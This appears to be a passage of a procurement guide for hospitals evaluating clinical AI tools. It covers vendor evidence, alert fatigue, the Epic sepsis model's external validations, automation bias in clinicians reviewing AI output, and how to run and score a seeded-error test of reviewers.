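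A buyer can test whether a figure like this is plausible. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, a seller would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The invented hospital, at 200 drafts a day, would need about four years to produce that many. The buyer can ask how many summaries the seller checked, who checked them, and what counted as severe.

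Doctors in the US could receive government incentive payments for using certified electronic health records, and eClinicalWorks was one of the largest sellers. The US Department of Justice alleged that the company had concealed from its certifier that its software did not meet the certification requirements. The software was supposed to retrieve any drug code from a complete database, but according to the government, the company had typed in just the 16 codes that the certification test required. In May 2017, the company and three of its founders and executives agreed to pay most of a $155 million settlement, with three other employees paying smaller sums. The settlement resolved the allegations without determining liability.

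Certification can also be weak when nobody alleges deception. In *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards* (2015), Ratwani, Benda and colleagues examined usability reports from 41 vendors whose electronic health record products had all been certified. Usability tests should show whether clinicians can use the software safely and without confusion. The accepted standard was at least 15 test participants, but 63% of the vendors had used fewer. Only 22% had tested their product on at least 15 people with clinical backgrounds. A third had not described their design process, although the rules required it.

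These reports are more than a decade old and concern records software, so a buyer can't use them to judge how well today's AI sellers test their products. They are still a reason to ask for the test report itself, because a buyer who had seen only the certificate would not have known who took part in the tests.

### Evidence to ask for before choosing

The most useful evidence is a study that tests the reviewer and the tool together. Suppose one tool makes ten important errors a day and doctors catch nine of them, while another makes six and doctors catch three. The second tool is more accurate, but three of its errors reach patients each day, compared with one from the first. If sellers report only their tools' accuracy, the second will look better.

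In a good study, the reviewers resemble the buyer's staff and have about as much time as those staff will. The researchers count the errors before and after review, and compare the result with that of clinicians who work without the tool. Few sellers may have such a study, but a buyer can still give points to those that do and treat any other seller's catch rate as an assumption until the buyer has tested it.

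The seller's figures also need to come from patients like the buyer's, because performance can drop sharply in a new place, as an outside evaluation of the Epic sepsis model found. The FDA recommends that sellers describe their data well enough for clinicians to judge whether the patients are similar, and the buyer can ask for results broken down by language, age and type of case.

A seller's test report is useful only if someone acts on it. The Auditor General of Ontario also examined a face recognition service that the government had bought to verify people's identities online. In its own 2022 report, the vendor described its test group of 214 people as "too small". A second test covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry had not challenged either report by the time of the audit, though it has since said that it is testing the service with a more diverse group of users.

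A live demonstration should run on the buyer's own system, with cases the seller has not seen. That makes it harder for a seller to prepare for the test the way the government alleged eClinicalWorks did. For a scribe, the cases could include strong accents, several speakers and a change of mind about a prescription. For the discharge summary tool, the hospital could use old records with patients' identities removed.

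The more consultations a panel watches, the more likely it is to see a tool's serious errors. A tool that makes a serious error in one consultation out of ten has an 81% chance of making none in two consultations, but only about a 4% chance of making none in 30. A panel may not have time to watch 30 consultations for every bidder, but it could for the two or three finalists.

The demonstration should include the review. One of the hospital's own doctors can open a draft, find the source of a statement, correct an error and confirm that the correction reaches the final record. If the doctor has to open three other screens to check a dose, the panel will see that before signing a contract.

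Finally, the buyer should choose which existing customers to speak to, because sellers naturally suggest satisfied ones. Published testimonials may be even less reliable. Vescera (2026) reported in *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website* that the website of one scribe on Ontario's list carried testimonials from doctors who appear not to exist.

A buyer can instead ask for a full list of customers, including those that have stopped using the product, and pick several with similar patients and the same electronic health record. It should speak to the people who review the output as well as the managers who bought the tool. It could ask a doctor there how long the last review took, what the last serious error was, and who noticed it.

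## Working out how much review staff can do

A hospital can estimate how much review time a tool needs by multiplying the number of outputs by the minutes each check takes. The invented hospital expects 200 draft discharge summaries a day. Suppose the seller promises that the tool will save doctors five minutes of writing per summary, or 1,000 minutes a day, but doesn't subtract the time they spend checking.

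| Time per check | Review time per day | What remains of the 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 minutes | 900 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 800 minutes | 200 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1,000 minutes | Nothing |
| 6.5 minutes | 1,300 minutes | A loss of 300 minutes |

If a careful check takes four minutes, as in the bottom row, the hospital keeps only a fifth of the promised saving. Four minutes is plausible, since reviews in Takayama and colleagues' simulated trial took about that long.

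With 30-second checks, the hospital keeps 90% of the saving, or 900 minutes. A business case that counts on all 900 therefore depends on poor review, even if nobody intended that. Once managers have booked extra patients into that time, the doctors no longer have 800 minutes for checking.

The hospital can also work out how many more errors careful review would stop. Suppose four-minute checks catch nine of the day's ten important errors and 30-second checks catch three. The longer checks then take 700 extra minutes and stop six more errors, which is just under two hours of a doctor's time for each. That may be worthwhile if the error is a wrong dose that would put a patient back in hospital, but managers should decide this openly before they sign the contract.

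A buyer should ask whether the seller's claimed time saving accounts for the time staff spend reviewing drafts and correcting them. The buyer should also divide the total review time among the staff who will do it. If 20 doctors share 800 minutes equally, each has 40 minutes of review on top of the other checks the hospital already requires.

### How often clinicians override alerts

Many of those other checks are alerts. Researchers often say that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) traces this range to a 2006 review of drug safety alerts by van der Sijs and colleagues.

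Later reviews give similar ranges. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Across the studies, experts, usually pharmacists or doctors, judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. The share was at least 63.4% for drug allergy alerts, but ranged from zero to 95% for alerts about interactions between drugs. All five studies that examined harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

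These ranges are too wide for a buyer to assume that its own clinicians' overrides are mostly right or mostly wrong. The studies covered different alerts and settings, and each research team wrote its own criteria for an appropriate override.

More recent override rates are no better. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, cite a newer systematic review that found rates of 44% to 97% for drug allergy alerts. At their own hospital in Alabama, clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 such alerts in 2023. Most of these overrides were probably justified. The patient had received the drug before in 70% of cases, and the drug exactly matched the one on the patient's allergy list in fewer than 10%.

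Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often anticipate false alerts and pick a meaningless reason for overriding them, such as the default option. This makes the recorded reasons less reliable for judging whether overrides were appropriate.

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 28 of the 382 medication alerts that researchers reviewed (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so the share among all alerts may have been higher.

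### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

Alert fatigue has two common explanations. One is overload, in which people receive so much information that they struggle to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the more often they see it. A hospital that blames overload would cut the number of alerts, while one that blames desensitisation might redesign old alerts to look new.

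Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations with records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug allergies and interactions.

To test for overload, the researchers measured three things:

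- **Amount of work:** how many patients and visits each clinician had.
- **Complexity:** how many alerts the clinician received per visit, and how many illnesses the patients had.
- **Uninformative alerts:** what share of alerts were repeats to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Nobody could read more than a million alerts to see which were useful, so repeats stood in for useless ones.

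To test for desensitisation, they followed six new reminders and looked for a fall in acceptance after the first months.

The results mostly supported overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each extra one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats. These are relative falls, so a 30% drop would lower an acceptance rate of 20% to 14%. The number of patients and visits made no measurable difference.

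The patterns for drug alerts were similar but statistically weaker. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of these alerts, so the rate had little room to fall further.

Of the six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak followed by a decline. Later in the season, more patients have probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, and other studies suggest that it happens. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul for 18 months after it introduced new drug alerts. The doctors overrode 61.9% of the alerts, and the rate rose after the first year. The increase was larger among doctors who received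 more alerts, so both explanations may be right. A hospital that stops measuring after six months of good results could miss the decline.

In the New York study, Ancker and colleagues counted visits per year but had no data on time pressure or interruptions. They measured whether clinicians accepted alerts, not whether they should have. The study therefore does not show that a doctor can check any number of drafts as long as each one is simple.

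The clinicians in the study typically received more than 4,000 reminders and 1,000 drug alerts a year, which is over 20 every working day. A hospital buying an AI tool needs to add the checks the tool requires to a total like this. If it approves each product separately, it may count on the same spare minutes of staff time for several of them.

### Why most alerts about a rare condition are false

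Most alerts can be wrong even when the software is fairly accurate. Suppose a hospital has 400 inpatients, eight of whom have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its software has a sensitivity of 75%, which means it gives an alert for 75% of patients with sepsis. Its specificity is 90%, which means it gives no alert for 90% of patients without sepsis.

| | Has sepsis (8) | Does not have sepsis (392) | Total |
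|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 6 | 39 | 45 |
| No alert | 2 | 353 | 355 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be correct. Here it is 6 out of 45, or 13%. If *p* is the share of patients who have the condition, then:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The false alerts come from the 392 patients without sepsis. A 10% error rate in that group produces 39 false alerts, while the eight patients with sepsis can produce at most eight true ones. Improving the sensitivity to 100% would therefore raise the positive predictive value only to 17%. Improving the specificity to 99% would raise it to 60%, because false alerts would drop from 39 to four.

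The same software's alerts would also be correct more often where sepsis is more common. If 80 of the 400 patients had it, 65% of alerts would be correct. A seller that tested its product in an intensive care unit could honestly report a higher figure than an ordinary ward would get.

Sellers may prefer to quote the negative predictive value, which is the share of patients without an alert who don't have the condition. In this example it is over 99%, but software that never gave an alert would score 98%, because 98% of the patients don't have sepsis.

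The hospital can use these numbers to estimate how much staff time the alerts will take. If a nurse or doctor spends ten minutes on each alert, the 45 alerts take seven and a half hours, or 75 minutes for each septic patient found. Staff may already be treating some of those six patients, in which case they learn nothing new from the alert.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses how high the score must be to trigger an alert.

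Epic's own tests gave an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and measured an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them. It flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis.

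Many of the correct flags wouldn't have helped much either, because clinicians were already giving those patients antibiotics in time. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 flagged stays.

Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. A buyer comparing two accuracy figures should first check that both use the same definition.

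Epic disputed the study. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had set the threshold low to include as many patients as possible. Epic also pointed out that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. Epic was right that a higher threshold would produce fewer false alerts, but it would also miss at least as many septic patients, and the model had already missed two-thirds of them at the study's threshold.

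According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic also cited a study of about 11,500 patients in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. That study compared the periods before and after the alerts began, so other changes in care might explain the difference. The model's accuracy was also poor outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the original model and found an AUROC of 0.65.

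Epic released a revised model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which is clearly better than the original model's 0.65 to 0.84 and in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

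But most of the revised model's alerts are still false. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%. Two of the sites show how much this depends on the patients:

| | MetroHealth, Cleveland | Oregon Health & Science University |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity | 96% | 88% |
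| Positive predictive value | 20% | 26% |

The model was better at ruling out sepsis in Cleveland, but a larger share of its alerts were correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. The model can't score people reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded those who developed sepsis before then. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

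These positive predictive values count each encounter once, but staff may receive several alerts about the same patient. Counting every score separately, the researchers calculated that staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an even larger gap at three hospitals near Boston. They studied a version that Epic had not trained on local patients and that ran without showing staff its scores. Its positive predictive value was 14.5% per hospital stay but only 4% per prediction, which means 24 false alerts for each true one. A seller could quote either number, so the buyer has to ask which one it is getting.

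Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the revised model by August 2025. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

### A correct alert that did not help patients

Better accuracy might not be enough. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested an alert that was almost always right. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often overlook because it has no symptoms. The software only had to apply a standard definition to each patient's blood test results. Of the 6,030 patients in the trial, only 11 turned out not to have the condition.

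The trial took place at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The software randomly assigned each patient to an alert or to usual care. For patients in the alert group, a message with a link to suggested tests popped up when a doctor or other prescriber opened the record.

Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had worsened, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% in the usual care group. The difference was not significant. Doctors did notice the alerts, since they recorded the injury more often (70% of patients against 63%) and ordered slightly more fluids and urine tests.

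At the two hospitals that didn't train doctors, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, against 8.6% of those receiving usual care. The researchers thought chance was an unlikely explanation, but they couldn't find another. Neither extra fluids nor the number of other alerts accounted for the deaths. With only 765 patients at these two hospitals and no explanation, the result doesn't establish that alerts kill patients, but it is a reason to test alerts more carefully.

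The software in the trial generated 226,316 alerts, including those it logged silently for the usual care group. That is an average of almost 38 per patient, and each patient's alerts went to a median of seven different people.

Later research is a little more encouraging. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies and found no reduction in deaths, but kidney injury got worse in fewer patients. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 2,208 patients that added a package of recommended care to the alert. Doctors changed what they did, but patients did no better.

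The 2021 alert notified doctors of a patient's problem but gave no advice specific to that patient. Some of the same researchers later tested alerts sent only for patients taking a drug that could make the injury worse (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*). The Hospitalist reported that doctors stopped more of these drugs and that one subgroup had better outcomes.

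Before paying for any alert, a buyer can ask the seller what the clinician should do on receiving it and whether doing so helps patients. If the seller has no answer, the hospital's staff will be reading alerts they can't use.

### Ways to reduce the load

**Removing low-value alerts** has some direct evidence to support it. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts. Pharmacists' override rate then fell from 93% to 86%, so they were still overriding most alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) describes another hospital project that reduced allergy alerts by dropping those about inactive ingredients.

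Hospitals could probably remove many more alerts. Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its drug allergy alerts because the patients had apparently tolerated the drug before, but they haven't tested whether this would be safe. Ancker and colleagues suggest cutting repeats about the same patient, which made up 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts for the typical clinician, but they didn't test this either. A hospital that removes alerts should also check whether their absence has harmed anyone.

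**Tiering** means sorting alerts by severity so that only the serious ones interrupt people. This makes sense if minor alerts distract people from serious ones, and some evidence suggests they do. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians were more likely to wrongly override a warning about the blood thinner warfarin when they received more non-critical alerts at the same time.

The Seoul hospital used a gentler design for all its drug alerts. They appeared beneath the prescription in red, orange or blue, depending on severity, and doctors could carry on without responding. The 61.9% override rate was lower than at many other hospitals. But Cha and colleagues had no comparison group, and the rate later rose, so the study can't show how much the design helped. In the most extreme form of tiering, the software blocks the order, which raises separate questions about the reviewer's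 authority.

**Muting** stops further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues (2026) calculated that muting the revised Epic model for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones would still be false. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour pause, the model's AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. They think early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis. A hospital that wants to mute alerts should first simulate muting on its own records and count both the alerts it would avoid and the cases it would miss.

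**Batching** means collecting outputs to check together at a set time. Wong and colleagues suggest that a hospital could put patients with high sepsis scores on a watchlist for a team meeting, but they didn't measure whether this works. It could easily be too slow, since at one of their four sites the typical correct alert came only 1.9 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Staff who read the list twice a day would miss the best chance to treat many of those patients early.

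Batching is safer for work that can wait, such as routine letters, but it can make review harder if the reviewer relies on memory. The hospital would have to measure whether fewer interruptions make up for that difficulty.

The invented hospital could also use the tool for fewer summaries. Suppose 75 of its 200 daily summaries are complicated, and the tool saves ten minutes of writing on each. The other 125 are simple, and it saves two minutes on each. Together these make up the promised 1,000 minutes. If every check takes four minutes, the hospital loses two minutes on every simple summary. If it used the tool only for the complicated ones, it would save 750 minutes of writing, spend 300 on review and keep 450, compared with 200 if it used the tool for everything. Complicated summaries probably take longer to check, but even at six minutes each the hospital would keep 300.

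## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A hospital can give its doctors four minutes for each draft and still not know whether they find the errors. To find out, someone has to give them drafts with known errors and count how many they correct. Researchers have done this in several experiments, and a buyer can do it with its own staff before signing a contract.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

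*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Its 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with suggestions from an AI system. The study calls them physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers had edited the AI's answers by hand, but told participants that it had been 96% accurate in validation.

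The sounds came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right about nine sounds in the first block, six in the second, five in the third, and none in the last. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The sounds hadn't become harder. Half the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those unaided answers did not decline. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of its errors, compared with the 50% they would have caught by guessing at random.

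Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and participants' confidence in their own answers fell by about as much. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

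In the opening block, the AI alone would have scored 90%, so the participants made a good system worse. The researchers propose two possible standards for successful oversight: people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. A buyer can apply either standard only if it has measured the AI and its staff separately.

Participants worked in a quiet room with no patient in front of them, and the AI's performance collapsed within 40 cases. A real malfunction might develop more slowly or be subtler, and a doctor on a ward has more distractions, so real reviewers could easily do worse. But they would also have the patient's symptoms and test results to check the AI's output against.

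### Errors in discharge papers and messages

Reviewers may catch one kind of error and miss another in the same document. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes a trial at a children's emergency department that compared 58 AI-drafted sets of discharge papers with 59 that staff assembled from templates. The drafts contained two kinds of error in equal numbers:

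| Error in the AI's draft | Corrected by clinicians | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| A statement with no support in the record | 18 of 22 | 82% |
| An abbreviation expanded wrongly | 6 of 22 | 27% |

An incorrectly expanded abbreviation might turn "MS" into multiple sclerosis when the doctor meant mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. This error reads like ordinary medical prose, whereas an invented event may surprise a doctor who has just treated the child. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a log of edits would have looked reassuring.

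The trial found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records, so most of the missed errors were probably harmless. But a hospital can't assume its own reviewers will miss only harmless ones.

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 20 primary care doctors answered 18 simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

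### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
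|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As Sánchez points out, the experiment used no real AI, and the supposed AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The experiment shows that radiologists can follow bad advice, but not how often they do so at work.

An AI can also mislead people by failing to mark a problem. In another study in the review, ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A buyer that tests reviewers only on false marks would miss this effect.

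Sellers sometimes offer explanations as a remedy, reasoning that a doctor who sees the AI's reasoning will notice when it is bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this before today's systems existed. According to The Hospitalist, they surveyed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. Each clinician diagnosed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, and about half of them saw explanations with the AI's predictions.

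According to PSL Hub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. Yet some of those explanations revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

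Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult a language model. Those whose model gave seriously wrong advice in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose model gave no such advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

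### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Many oversight designs require reviewers to form a view before they see the AI's answer, because reviewers who see it first may anchor on it and then look for evidence that fits it.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

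The heart-sound trial suggests the opposite. In the last block, participants who judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer classified 52% correctly, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Those who judged first had often been right, but then changed their answers to agree with the AI.

With only 24 people in each group, this result doesn't prove that judging first does harm. Based on the published spread of scores, the 95% interval for the 13-point gap runs from about 27 points in favour of seeing the AI first to two points in favour of judging first. But the trial was designed to test whether judging first helps, and it gave no sign that it does.

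The two results are compatible. Deferring to an AI is a mistake only when the AI is wrong, so a design that reduces deference won't necessarily raise accuracy. The tasks also differed. Someone who has tentatively classified a faint murmur as "normal" may defer to the AI more easily than someone who has worked out a diagnosis from a patient's history.

A study now enrolling at University Hospitals of Leicester may provide evidence on whether reviewers should look at an image before or after seeing the AI output. In *AI Timing in Chest X-ray Interpretation Using Eye-Tracking (CREAITED)*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, about 24 professionals will read chest X-rays in both orders, at least four weeks apart. According to the registration, direct evidence on timing is limited, although clinical guidance generally favours looking at the image first. The study's main outcome is reading time, so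 it may not show which order helps reviewers catch more errors.

Judging first also takes time. At the invented hospital, a doctor could note the diagnosis, medicine changes and follow-up plan before opening each draft. If that took one minute per draft, it would use up all 200 minutes a day that the hospital expects to save with four-minute checks. The hospital should therefore test both sequences before adopting the slower one.

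Recording a doctor's independent judgement also shows the hospital when an AI has led the doctor to abandon a correct answer, which a record of final decisions alone cannot show. The heart-sound researchers think this practice may also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

### Whether reviewers lose their skills

A reviewer who comes to depend on an AI may get worse at finding what it misses. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel.

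Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, and compared the three months before the centres introduced it with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

The drop is large enough to matter, but AI may not have caused all of it. Sánchez notes that a change in patients or season could also explain it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against blaming AI alone.

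A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

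| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps, five found more and two stayed about the same. But three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

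Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other patients at the time, but that can't be the whole explanation. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced, though ordinary learning over that time might have hidden a loss.

To find out whether its reviewers will lose their skills, a buyer needs to measure how well they work without the tool before they start using it. It shouldn't assume the answer either way.

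### Setting up a seeded-error test

The heart-sound trial prompted the consultant Mark Neely to recommend, in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), that executives who rely on human oversight check their reviewers with a seeded-error test.

The hypothetical hospital could test its reviewers with 300 draft discharge summaries, 60 of which contain a single planted error. If 20 doctors each review 15 drafts at four minutes per draft, the test takes each doctor an hour.

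The test should use realistic errors. The best source is the tool's own mistakes, which the panel can collect during the live demonstration, and published research can fill the gaps. In 2024, Williams, Bains and colleagues examined the errors in each section of emergency discharge summaries drafted by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Those models are obsolete, but the same section-by-section check works on a new tool.

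The hospital could plant 12 errors for each of the five items in its claim, from diagnosis to follow-up plan, including omissions and believable mistakes such as a wrongly expanded abbreviation. Catching a dose a thousand times too high would show only that doctors notice obvious errors. Two clinicians should agree that each error is important and that a reviewer could find it using the records on screen.

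**The test should include correct outputs.** The other 240 drafts, which are correct, show how often doctors reject or spoil good work. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI correctly flagged every severe case among 200 heart scans, yet most of the five cardiologists' errors persisted. Editing can also remove useful material. JUCM reports that in the South Korean study of emergency discharge notes, physicians' edited versions scored slightly lower for completeness than the AI's drafts (4.23 against 4.34 out of five).

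Clinicians have to check these 240 drafts before the test. If the tool makes important errors in 5% of its drafts, about 12 of them will already be faulty, and without this check a doctor who corrects one would lose marks.

**The test should use the buyer's own staff at their normal workload.** The hospital should pick reviewers at random from those who will do the job, because volunteers may be unusually careful. The reviewers should work ordinary shifts, including nights, with the usual interruptions and the planned four minutes. Participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked, which few wards would allow.

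The claim also requires a reviewer who treated the patient. If its privacy rules allow the tool to process the records, the hospital can give each doctor test drafts about their own recent patients whose real summaries have already gone out. The test drafts must stay in a separate copy of the system so that no planted error reaches a patient or a family doctor.

Staff should know that a test is taking place, but not how many errors it contains or which drafts contain them. They may still become more alert, because one draft in five will contain a planted error, compared with the expected one in 20. At the realistic rate, the hospital would need 1,200 drafts to include 60 errors, which would take 80 hours to review. It could compromise by testing more doctors for longer, or accept that its result probably slightly overstates how well doctors catch errors.

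The test is scored on the final document, and an error counts as caught only if the doctor corrects it or holds the draft back, regardless of other edits. The software can also log whether the doctor opened the draft and the medication chart, which helps the hospital tell whether the doctor missed the error or never read the draft.

### Working out what the result means

Suppose the doctors catch 25 of the 60 errors, or 42%. Another 60 errors would probably give a slightly different figure, so the hospital needs a range. If *p* is the share caught and *n* the number of planted errors, a simple 95% interval is:

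*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

This gives 29% to 54%. The Wilson score method, which is more reliable for small tests and for rates near zero or 100%, gives 30% to 54%. Either way, the result is far below the hospital's required 90% and would fail even an 80% requirement, so a test of this size is enough to expose poor review.

It takes much more evidence to confirm good review, as these Wilson intervals show:

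| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of 60 | 42% | 30–54% |
| 54 of 60 | 90% | 80–95% |
| 59 of 60 | 98% | 91–100% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85–93% |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91–97% |

Doctors who catch 54 of 60 errors score 90%, but their true rate could be as low as 80%. For the whole confidence interval to lie above 90%, they could miss at most one of the 60. The hospital should decide before the test whether the whole interval must be above 90% or only the score. If it decides afterwards, a panel that already likes the product would be tempted to choose the easier rule.

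The formula treats the 60 errors as independent, but they aren't quite, because a careless doctor tends to miss several. Statisticians allow for this by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of errors each doctor sees and *r* measures how alike one doctor's results are, from zero to one. With three errors each and an *r* of 0.2, the 60 errors count as about 43 independent ones, and the interval for 25 catches widens to between 28% and 56%. If three doctors reviewed 20 errors each, with the same *r*, the 60 would count as only about 13. It is therefore better to spread the errors across many doctors.

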